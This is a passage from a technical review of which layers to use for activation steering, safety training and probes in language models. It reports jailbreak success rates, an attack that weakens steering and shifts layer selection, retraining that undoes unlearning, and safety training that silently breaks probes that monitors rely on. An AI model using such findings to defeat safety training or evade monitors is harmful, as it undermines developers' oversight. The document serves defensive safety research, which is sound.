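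The headline numbers overstate the attack's effect on steering. In one test on Qwen3-14B, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.81 to 0.87, and the attack then lowered it to 0.21. Since steering had added only 0.06, most of that drop must come from a change in the model's answer without steering. A better measure is how often steering pushes the answer in the intended direction, which fell from 90% to 41% in the same test.

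Le and Le also altered the examples that a developer would use to choose a layer. They tested LayerNavigator, which scores each layer without running any steering. The score is the sum of how well the layer separates positive from negative examples and how closely individual pairs agree with the average direction. With difference-of-means vectors, altering the examples moved the highest-scoring layer by 1 to 7 layers on average, depending on the model and behavior. With directions from principal component analysis, it moved by as many as 20 layers in the largest model.

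On clean examples in Qwen3-14B, the layer LayerNavigator selected for difference-of-means vectors was one or two layers from the best layer found by a full search. On altered examples, it was 9 to 17 layers away. Developers can reduce the risk of selecting a poor layer by including misspelled and reworded questions in the selection data and by testing steering at the leading candidate layers.

### Can one layer serve several behaviors?

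A developer can probably steer several behaviors at the same layer of a model, at least when steering them one at a time. The layers Raj selected for the seven behaviors fall within three neighboring layers in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and within five in Llama 3.1. Panickssery and colleagues also found that steering had its largest effect on all seven behaviors at similar layers. Layer 13 is a reasonable starting point for Llama 2 or Mistral. In Llama 3.1, sycophancy may need a separate check at layer 16.

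The 42% depth shared by the Llama models doesn't carry over to other model families. In Qwen2.5, it corresponds to layer 11, six to eight layers before the ones that Raj's search selected.

When several behaviors are steered at once, the vectors add up. Two vectors at right angles, each 20% as long as the activation, together change it by about 28% of its length. Raj found that capability losses tend to grow with relative strength, so two settings that are acceptable separately may be too damaging together. Raj and Panickssery and colleagues chose their layers by steering one behavior at a time, so a developer who wants to combine several would have to test the combination.

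## Which layers should safety training change?

Safety training has worked at depths from about 10% to 95% of a model, and there is little evidence that any one depth is best. Researchers mostly chose layers for the main methods by trying a few and keeping what worked. Activations for harmful and harmless requests consistently start to diverge in about the same stretch of a model, whichever harmful requests researchers use, but attempts to define that stretch as an exact band of "safety layers" have not held up.

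Unlike steering, training changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation. A developer has to decide where to compute the loss, the number training is meant to reduce, and which weights may change. A loss computed on the activations at layer 20 can change layer 20 and the layers before it, but not later layers, because they don't affect those activations.

The four best-known methods make these choices differently:

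| Method | Aim | Where the training signal comes from | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful text as the model writes it | Activations, with the loss on harmful text at layers 10 and 20 of 32 | Small added matrices in layers 0 to 20 |
| RMU | Remove hazardous knowledge | Activations at one layer | That layer and the two before it |
| Latent adversarial training | Keep behavior safe when something disturbs the activations | Usually the model's output, with disturbances at four layers | Depends on the training method it is added to |
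| Freezing safety layers | Preserve refusal during later fine-tuning | The new task | Everything outside a band of layers |

### Circuit breakers

Once a jailbreak gets past a model's refusal training, the model can usually still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the writing itself. They use one loss for harmful text and another for ordinary text:

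harmful text: max(0, cosine similarity of h_new and h_old)

ordinary text: length of (h_new − h_old)

h_old is the activation in the original model, and h_new is the activation in the model being trained. The first loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles, for example when h_old is (3, 4) and h_new is (4, −3). Later layers then no longer receive the direction that the original model used to continue the harmful text. The second loss penalizes any change on ordinary text.

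For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues computed the loss on harmful text at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the frozen original weights) in layers 0 to 20. For a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B, they computed that loss only at layer 16, with adapters in layers 14 to 16. They tuned their settings on a validation set of attacks, but their reported comparisons vary the loss and the training data, not the depth. Both arrangements worked, so the exact layers may not matter much.

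Across ten tests, most of them jailbreaks, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama. General test scores barely changed. However, Llama refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

A monitor gave most of the protection that circuit breakers did. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same data, stopped the model whenever the network flagged a token, and set the threshold so that the rate of false refusals was about the same. Across five tests, attacks on Llama succeeded 6.8% of the time with the monitor, 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% with neither. The attackers didn't know about the monitor, so it might do worse against people who did. The monitor read Llama's final layer, and the comparison doesn't show whether reading an earlier layer would have narrowed the gap.

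Which layers the loss on harmful text is applied to seems to matter more than which layers have trainable weights. Layers 0 to 9 also had adapters, but in one example where a harmful reply had already begun, the activations at layer 5 hardly changed. The large changes started at layer 10, the first layer with that loss.

### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and a method for making models forget such knowledge. The method became known as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. In the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives, its loss is

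‖h_new − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖h_new − h_old‖² on ordinary text

The vector u is a random direction fixed during training, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. The results below come from an early version that instead pushed activations along the difference between prompts that call the model a novice and prompts that call it an expert.

The loss uses one layer, and training changes only that layer and the two before it. *The WMDP Benchmark* justifies this choice as sufficient in practice and as saving enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters. This choice is not evidence that the knowledge is stored in those three layers.

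| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Linear probes trained on the altered models did little better than guessing (25%) at any layer. Unlearning can't explain this result for the layers before the three that changed, because their activations are the same as in the original model. A linear probe presumably couldn't read the answers there before unlearning either.

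Later work treats the layer as a setting to tune. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tried layers 3 and 17 of Llama-3 8B and selected layer 3, at 9% depth. Most combinations of settings in its search either left the model unaffected or significantly damaged it. Two layers are too few to show a trend, and the search also varied other settings. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separately tunes the layer where the loss is applied and the layers that are updated, instead of keeping the original three-layer window.

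Unlearning also removed too much. Zephyr lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which is useful to students and defenders. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations regardless of which features they contain, and proposes disturbing them more selectively. If this is right, moving RMU to another layer won't fix the problem by itself.

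### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train a model while an adversary interferes with its activations. The adversary searches for a vector δ, up to a fixed length, that makes a bad answer as likely as possible when added to the prompt's activations. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway:

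adversary: choose δ to minimize loss(bad answer, given h + δ)

training: choose weights to minimize loss(good answer, given h + δ)

The hope is that a model trained against the worst disturbances will also resist jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

Disturbing several layers usually worked better than disturbing one. After some experimenting, Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb, using layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior). When they combined the method with RMU, it worked best immediately before RMU's own layer. The right depth therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the training is doing.

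On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate across six kinds of harmful request was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training, and 1.8% when Sheshadri and colleagues added disturbances at the embeddings and the four layers. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They didn't test embedding disturbances alone on this model, so the contribution of the deeper layers is unclear. They did test them alone on Llama-2-7B, and the model was more robust on average when the four layers were disturbed too.

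### Is there a band of safety layers?

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most specific claim about depth, based on comparing last-token activations for pairs of requests. In the first layers, the activations for a harmful and a harmless request are about as similar as those for two harmless requests. In later layers, a gap opens between the two kinds of pairs, widens and then levels off. The models did not show the same pattern before safety training, which suggests that the training creates it.

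The method finds the edges of the band by multiplying the weights of some layers by a constant and counting how often the model refuses 731 requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. It then extends the band one layer at a time. Strengthening a layer that matters for safety should increase refusals, so the band ends where refusals peak.

Baek's lecture slides on the paper list the resulting bands as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. In both Llama models, the band ends at the layer where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

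Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both steps on the same four models with nine new sets of harmful requests. The gap between harmful and harmless requests appeared at nearly the same depths, but the edges of the band varied. Depending on the set, refusals peaked when the band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama-2-7B, and at layer 13, 16 or 28 in Llama-3-8B.

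The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li, Su and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. Different counting could explain why they couldn't reproduce the original numbers. But the peaks also moved when they changed the requests and kept the same judge, so the band's upper edge appears to depend on the test data.

Searching for smaller parts hasn't produced a stable answer either. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for individual neurons that matter for safety and found them mainly in the first several layers, not the middle. Li, Su and colleagues ran that search with ten datasets and measured

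overlap = (neurons selected with every dataset) / (neurons selected with at least one)

The overlap was 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the model. Removing neurons that also matter for ordinary requests reduced it to between 0.14 and 0.19. Much of what these searches find is apparently either specific to the dataset or needed for general language ability.

### Does the effect survive further training?

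When a customer fine-tunes a model for a new task, its refusals can weaken even if the new data are harmless. Freezing the safety layers is meant to prevent this. According to Baek's slides, models fine-tuned with frozen safety layers gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the new task. Zhao et al. also preserved safety by protecting the neurons they had identified. But Li, Su and colleagues cite an earlier study in which freezing individual weights did not help, and suggest that other parts of the model may take over the function of the frozen ones.

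The published bands are only starting points because their upper edge is uncertain, but freezing can still be useful, since a developer can freeze a few extra layers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) instead uses the activations of safety-sensitive layers to find harmless-looking training examples that would weaken safety, and removes those examples before fine-tuning. Both approaches require control over the fine-tuning, so neither protects a model whose weights anyone can download and train.

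Further training can undo much of a model's unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a small amount of retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models on average, compared with 59.9% when latent adversarial training was used. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that its method doesn't prevent relearning in open models. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) addresses the same weakness, but its "layers" are parts of the training data, not layers of the network.

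Even if a model is not trained further, its good safety score can reflect only a small change inside it. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of one such model, OLMoE, until it answered safely in at least 99% of cases under three types of attack. Restoring the original routing for the prompts lowered the rate to between 54% and 61%, removing between half and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the attack. Training aimed at the experts involved in unsafe answers kept the rate at 94% to 96%. For these models, developers may need to choose between the router and the experts as well as choosing a layer.

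### Permanent changes compared with steering

Steering is easier to undo than training. A developer can turn steering off for a single request, while undoing training means loading the old weights, or removing the LoRA adapters if the change is kept separate in them. This is a drawback for open models, since anyone who runs the model can leave steering out. A trained change comes with the weights, although more training can weaken it.

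Training has an advantage over steering in limiting side effects. Circuit breakers and RMU both include a loss that penalizes changes in how the model processes ordinary text, while a plain steering vector has no such loss. Circuit breakers lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 0.6 points, whereas steering the middle layers to reduce false refusals lowered Llama-2-7B's by 6.7 points in the SCANS experiments. The models and goals differ, so this is only a rough comparison. But the side effects that remain after training affect every user, including virology students.

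Changes made by training are also slower to correct. If a circuit-broken model refuses a harmless kind of request, the developer can add examples to the ordinary text, train again and repeat the safety tests. The training took 20 minutes on one GPU for the 7B and 8B models. *PROSAFEPRUNE* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces false refusals by pruning the model. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU because its weight changes are hard to interpret and its training takes a lot of compute. Its alternative holds selected features of the activations at fixed values while the model runs, so a developer can inspect and change the list of features.

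Safety training can also stop existing monitors from working. Circuit breakers change the direction of activations on harmful text from layer 10 onward and often greatly increase their norm, so a probe fitted to the original model may no longer work at those layers. A probe that reads from a layer before the first altered one is unaffected. Developers who want both safety training and probes should train the model first, then fit the probes and set their thresholds. This order is unnecessary if they leave the model unchanged and retrain a copy of its last layers as a separate classifier.

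## Is the best layer for detection also the best layer for intervention?

In most models where researchers have measured both, the layer where probes detect a concept best and the layer where steering has the largest effect are several layers apart, and neither consistently comes first. In one set of three models, for example, steering truthfulness works best a few layers before the best layer for probing, while steering sentiment works best after it.

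The gap between the best detection layer and the best steering layer matters much more for steering than for detection. A probe at the best steering layer usually loses very little performance, because detection works about equally well across more than half of the model. A steering vector at the best detection layer typically loses about a quarter of its effect. At other layers where a probe works almost as well, steering can have almost no effect.

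### Where the two peaks fall

Wang and colleagues studied emotion in three models that take text, sound and images. Bajwa and Poesio studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. Sadeghi and Becker compared truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Karamat, Hassan and Chamon steered refusal in the part of a model that processes images. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) covers two speech models.

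The table gives relative depth in brackets where the studies allow it. Wang and colleagues count the last layer as 100%.

| Study | Model | Property | Best layer for detection | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Emotion | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal | Emotion | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Emotion | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |
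| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 12 (38%) | 11–15 (34–47%) |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes | 20 (63%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 19 (59%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 14 (44%) | 10 (31%) |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Qwen3.5-9B | Truthfulness | 16 (50%) | 14 (44%) |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Gemma-3-12B | Truthfulness | 24 (50%) | 21 (44%) |
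| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment | 14 (44%) | 28 (88%) |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Qwen3.5-9B | Sentiment | 18 (56%) | 28 (88%) |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Gemma-3-12B | Sentiment | 21 (44%) | 24 (50%) |
| Karamat and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B, image layers | Unsafe images | Clear separation at 20 | 7–10 |
| *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* | Whisper | Speaker's sex or gender | 9 | 23 |
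| *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* | HuBERT | Speaker's age | 13 | 12 |

Steering peaks at an earlier layer than detection in nine of the 15 rows and at a later layer in five, and the two overlap in the remaining row, deception. This tally is weak evidence, though, because some of the peaks rest on much better measurements than others.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in the same models

The most informative comparison is the one by Sadeghi and Becker, who read and steered at the same ten depths, from 12.5% to 87.5% of each model. For truthfulness, a probe classified answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. Steering added the difference of means, and its effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer:

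margin = log P(true answer) − log P(most likely false answer)

The largest effect in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.455, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.6. For sentiment, the probe separated positive from negative customer reviews. The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible" as the next word after a review. The table shows the results for Llama.

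| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.979 | 0.457 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
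| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 12 and 28, the AUROC for truthfulness falls by 0.021, while the steering effect falls by 97%. The steering effect drops more abruptly in Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. From layer 24 to layer 27, it falls from 0.381 to 0.046, while AUROC goes from 0.971 to 0.964. In all three models, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth upward, so a good probe score in those layers barely helps predict whether steering truthfulness will work.

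Steering can work in late layers, since sentiment steering stays strong to the last layer in Llama and keeps getting stronger with depth in Qwen3.5-9B. But the sentiment test measures only the next word, so a vector near the output could score well by making "great" more likely without affecting anything else the model writes. The truthfulness test covers whole answers, which makes it a better guide to steering a model's behavior.

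Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit on side effects at each layer. The limit was the side effect that the difference of means caused when the added vector was 10% as long as the activation (1% in Gemma). The layers are therefore comparable in relative strength but not in side effects. For truthfulness in Llama, the limit rose from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. The last layers steered truthfulness worst despite having the highest limits, so the unequal limits can't explain the decline in late layers. For sentiment, the unequal limits could make late layers look better than they are.

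The best direction for detection can also differ from the best direction for steering, even at the same layer. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from the plain difference of means to a probe that corrects for how widely the examples scatter. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. At about 44% depth, the best truthfulness probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means steered truthfulness well even though its AUROC as a probe was only 0.596. A developer who monitors and steers at the same layer will probably need a separate vector for each.

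### What does it cost to use one layer for both?

The table uses these sweeps to show how much performance a developer would lose by using either the best detection layer or the best steering layer for both tasks. The second column gives the steering effect at the best detection layer as a share of the largest effect at any layer. The third gives the drop in AUROC from the best detection layer to the best steering layer.

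| Concept and model | Steering effect kept at the best detection layer | AUROC lost at the best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 0.014 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 0.005 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 68% | 0.003 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 0.016 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 77% | 0.012 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 0.001 |

If the probe and the steering intervention have to share a layer, it makes sense to choose the layer that works best for steering and fit the probe there. But Sadeghi and Becker measured probes only by AUROC. As with the deception detectors of Al Zami and colleagues, an AUROC loss as small as 0.014 could be harmless or serious at the threshold a real monitor uses.

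The best detection layer can also change with the test examples. The 95% interval for the truthfulness AUROC at layer 14 of Llama runs from 0.952 to 0.968, and the scores of layers 12, 16 and 18 all lie within it. Two developers with different test examples could easily choose layer 12 and layer 18. Their probes would be about equally good, but truthfulness steering would work almost four times as well at layer 12. For sentiment, layer 12 would be the worse choice, because steering is more than twice as strong at layer 18.

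The best layer for detection can change when the data is split. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the probe direction on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other, layer 16 replaced layer 14 as the best place to detect sentiment in Llama, by a margin of 0.002.

### The 26-fold gap in emotion steering

Wang and colleagues report the largest difference. They found that steering was about 26 times as strong in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as at the best layer for detection. They added a direction for joy to the activations while the model wrote replies to neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed joy. At every steered layer, the added vector was 12% as long as the activation.

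| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27, the best for detection | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold figure compares the first row with the last, which differ in the number of layers as well as their position. With one layer in each case, the ratio is about seven. Even this difference is uncertain, because the interval for layer 18 just includes zero and overlaps the one for layer 27. Both ratios divide by the effect at layer 27, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the true effect there were 0.042, which is well within its interval, the 26-fold gap would be 13-fold.

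The number of layers steered can matter a lot. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models represent the topics of stories, steered near layer 9 because linear probes for all its topics were close to their best there. Steering a single layer with probe weights didn't change the model's behavior, and probes on later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted through to the output.

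Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by steering each of the 28 layers separately, using 16,800 generated replies in total. The effect was near zero in the first six layers and the last three. It peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). This makes it fairly clear that the last layer of this model is a poor place to steer joy. The evidence for the other emotions is weaker, because scores from a second judge, GPT-5.5, changed by only about 0.02 for anger and sadness when several layers were steered.

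The choice of layer 27 for detection is less well supported. Wang and colleagues trained probes on sound or images, tested them on text, and picked the layer where this transfer worked best. Accuracy there was about 56% across five emotions, compared with 20% for guessing. A developer who wants to monitor text would normally train the probe on text. The probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best on average across the three emotions. Choosing the first layer within 5% of the best score would therefore have identified the best layer for steering.

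Wang and colleagues set two criteria in advance for saying that the curves differ. Either the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers had to be below 0.30, or the peaks had to be at least five layers apart. The correlation test failed in every model:

- Qwen2.5-Omni had a correlation of 0.36 or 0.45, depending on the steering strength, with peaks seven layers apart at the higher strength.
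- Phi-4-Multimodal had a correlation of 0.55, with peaks ten layers apart.
- MiniCPM-o-4.5 had a correlation of 0.36, with peaks nine layers apart.

Steering tended to work somewhat better at layers with better probes, even though the detection and steering peaks were far apart. The distance test is also easy to pass, because two peaks placed at random among 28 layers would be at least five layers apart about 70% of the time. Two noisy or nearly flat curves could therefore pass it even if detection and steering did not differ systematically.

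Steering also failed to replicate in MiniCPM. Steering four of its layers changed the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, although the same method produced a clear effect of 0.415 in Phi-4. MiniCPM's steering peak at layer 19 therefore means little, because the model barely responded to steering at all. MiniCPM is also the only one of the three models in which detection peaked before steering. Without it, the order is consistent but rests on two models. Those two models' best steering depths, 48% and 74%, are about a quarter of the model apart, which is wide for what Wang and colleagues describe as a narrow band.

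### Changing the model's verdict or changing its behavior

The largest gaps for safety-related properties come from Bajwa and Poesio, whose best detection layers for high stakes and sycophancy are nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. They chose the steering layers by the model's yes-or-no verdict on transcripts that don't show the behavior, and steered only the transcript's tokens. Their measure compares the average of P(yes) − P(no) in three conditions:

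effect = (steered transcripts − unsteered transcripts) / (transcripts with the behavior − unsteered transcripts)

If steering moves the average verdict from −0.6 to −0.2, and the average for transcripts that really show the behavior is 0.2, the effect is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, meaning that steering moved the verdict halfway. Bajwa and Poesio measured this effect at each layer and chose the five neighboring layers with the highest total.

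This is a reasonable way to find where steering changes how the model reads a conversation, but it gives little evidence about where steering changes what the model does. To test behavior, the chosen layers were steered while the model wrote its own replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each reply from 1 to 10. Across 18 combinations of steering direction and test set, only three changed the average grade by more than 2 points at any steering strength.

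The contrast is clearest for high stakes. On real conversations, the strongest steering with a difference of means moved the model's verdict by 1.34, more than the full distance between low and high stakes, but raised the grade for its replies only from 1.7 to 2.4. On prompts like those in the training data, the same method did change behavior, raising the grade from 4.1 to 7.5. The other two exceptions are for sycophancy, where one steering strength raised the grade from about 1 to more than 9. On one test set, the coherence of those replies fell from 8.6 to 2.9, and at twice the strength both coherence and sycophancy dropped to 1.

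Bajwa and Poesio graded replies only at the layers they had chosen by the verdict, so another part of the model might control behavior better. Raj's search in the same model gives a reason to think so. It used the model's answers to questions and selected layer 16 for sycophancy, only three layers before Bajwa and Poesio's best detection layer. The difference in layers could also come from how the studies define sycophancy, since one defines it as agreement with a false fact and the other as agreement with an opinion.

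For deception, the best detection layer is close to the steering block partly because of how Bajwa and Poesio broke ties. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13, and they chose the earliest of the best layers. A detector at layer 20 would have been almost as good, but that is five layers after the steering block ends.

The best layer for detecting high stakes also seems to vary. An earlier study that Bajwa and Poesio cite used the same training data with a 70-billion-parameter model and selected layer 31 of 80, which is at 39% depth instead of 63%. That study ranked layers by accuracy and used a trained probe, so the difference may come from the method as much as from the model.

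### Refusal of unsafe images

Karamat and colleagues provide the one direct comparison for refusal, in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. They steered its vision encoder, a separate stack of layers that processes an image before the language layers use it. At layer 20 of this encoder, unsafe and safe images separate clearly along the difference of means. But steering along that direction at layers 18 to 20 hardly changed how often the model refused unsafe images, while steering at layers 7 to 10 could nearly eliminate refusals or make the model refuse almost every time.

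Instead of adding a fixed vector, their method multiplies the part of the activation that already lies along the direction:

h becomes h + a·(v·h)v, where v has length 1

Setting a = 1 doubles this component, and a = −1 would remove it. The table gives the percentage of images that the model refused when the researchers steered all image tokens. The safe images are difficult, and the model refused 32% of them even without steering.

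| Strength a | Layers 7–10, unsafe images | Layers 7–10, safe images | Layers 18–20, unsafe images | Layers 18–20, safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 32% | 84% | 32% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% | 82% | 32% |
| 2 | 70% | 44% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | 80% | 66% |
| −4 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 20% |

Steering the late layers does affect refusals of safe images, which range from 20% to 66%. The setting with the best balance in the table is also at the late layers, where a = −4 lowers refusals of safe images from 32% to 20% and leaves refusals of unsafe images at 84%. At the early layers, the same strength makes the model refuse almost everything. Steering the early layers therefore has a strong effect on refusal, but it doesn't control refusal more usefully than steering the late layers.

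The steering method may also account for part of the early layers' stronger response. It multiplies an existing component at each layer, so the changes can compound. If neighboring layers have nearly the same direction, a = 4 would multiply the component by 5 at each layer, or by up to 625 over four layers and 125 over three. Steering one layer at a time with an added vector of fixed relative length would make the comparison fairer.

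Karamat and colleagues measured the angles between activations, so they didn't rank layers by a trained probe either. They found that safe and unsafe images differ around layers 7 to 10 as well as 18 to 22. Their result shows that separation at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering along the same direction will work there, but not that detection is better at layer 20 than at layer 10. They steered only one model, and its image layers may not be a good guide to a text model's layers.

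### Can detection scores narrow the search?

Despite the distance between the peaks, detection scores can save a developer a lot of work. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, chose steering layers by how well the training examples separate along the steering direction itself. They project each example onto the difference of means and calculate

d′ = |average with the behavior − average without it| / √(average of the two variances)

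If the averages are 2 apart and the typical spread is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Calculating d′ uses the same activations that produced the steering vector, so scoring every layer requires no further runs of the model.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviors, including sycophancy, corrigibility and hallucination, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full search took 110 steered runs for each behavior, covering 22 layers at five strengths. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved 97%. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweeps, the best detection layers also kept close to 83% of the steering effect, so these studies agree more than their titles suggest.

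Some losses were much larger than the median. In five of the 15 combinations of model and behavior, steering at the layer with the highest d′ matched the accuracy of steering at the best layer, but in another five it achieved less than two thirds of the best improvement. Hallucination was the hardest case. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the share of intended answers from 36% to 48%, while steering at the best layer raised it to 80%. Each test had only 50 questions, so one question changes the result by 2 percentage points, and small differences between layers may be due to chance.

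Two features of the study make it more likely to find that detection and steering work best at the same layers. It measures detection at each layer along the same direction it uses for steering, while the best trained probe often uses a different direction. It also searches only layers 10 to 31, which leaves out most of the early block that Bajwa and Poesio selected for sycophancy and nearly the last quarter of the 42-layer Gemma model.

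The choice of metric may matter too, because d′ keeps rising after AUROC has almost reached its maximum. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a d′ of 4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998 and a d′ of 6 to 0.99999. Two layers with these values could be ranked by d′ but not by AUROC rounded to two decimals.

The method also worked on free text. Hundia and colleagues built new vectors from complete replies that the models wrote when instructed to show a behavior or its opposite. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 90% to 100% of the best improvement, depending on which tokens they used to build the vectors.

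Other results show that this isn't a general rule. In Whisper, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* found a rank correlation of 0.004 between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer. In HuBERT, with a different property, the correlation was 0.64, and the layer where the probe was most accurate was one layer away from the layer where steering helped most.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports cases where information is readable at much earlier layers than those where steering works. On tasks such as continuing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," with "Thursday", a nonlinear probe predicted the answer with 91% accuracy by layer 5 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Steering had no effect on these tasks at the middle layer and worked only in the late layers.

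The logit lens predicted the steering effect better than the probe did. It applies the model's unembedding step to an intermediate layer and checks whether the correct token ranks first. Across layers, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect on five such tasks. Some of this correlation arises because both rise with depth. After Billa corrected for depth, the correlation was 0.51.

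These tasks have one-word answers, so, like the sentiment test, they may favor late layers. The same measure would be hard to apply to sycophancy or deception, which no single word identifies. Billa's results still show that the best steering layer can come well after the layer where a property becomes readable. Bajwa and Poesio found the opposite for high stakes.

### Does the model use the direction it can be steered along?

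A direction can work for both detection and steering even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Suppose the deceptive examples in a training set are also more formal than the honest ones. The difference-of-means direction will then partly represent formality, and a probe can score well by detecting formal language. A strong enough push along that direction may still change how honest the replies are, either because the direction also partly represents deception or because a large push disrupts the answer.

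In a necessity check, researchers remove a direction by ablation and measure whether the behavior becomes less common. If it doesn't, the model can produce the behavior without that direction. Arditi and colleagues found that adding their refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. Together, these results are stronger evidence of the direction's role in refusal than steering alone would provide. A developer can compare candidate layers by removing the direction found at each one and measuring how much the behavior declines.

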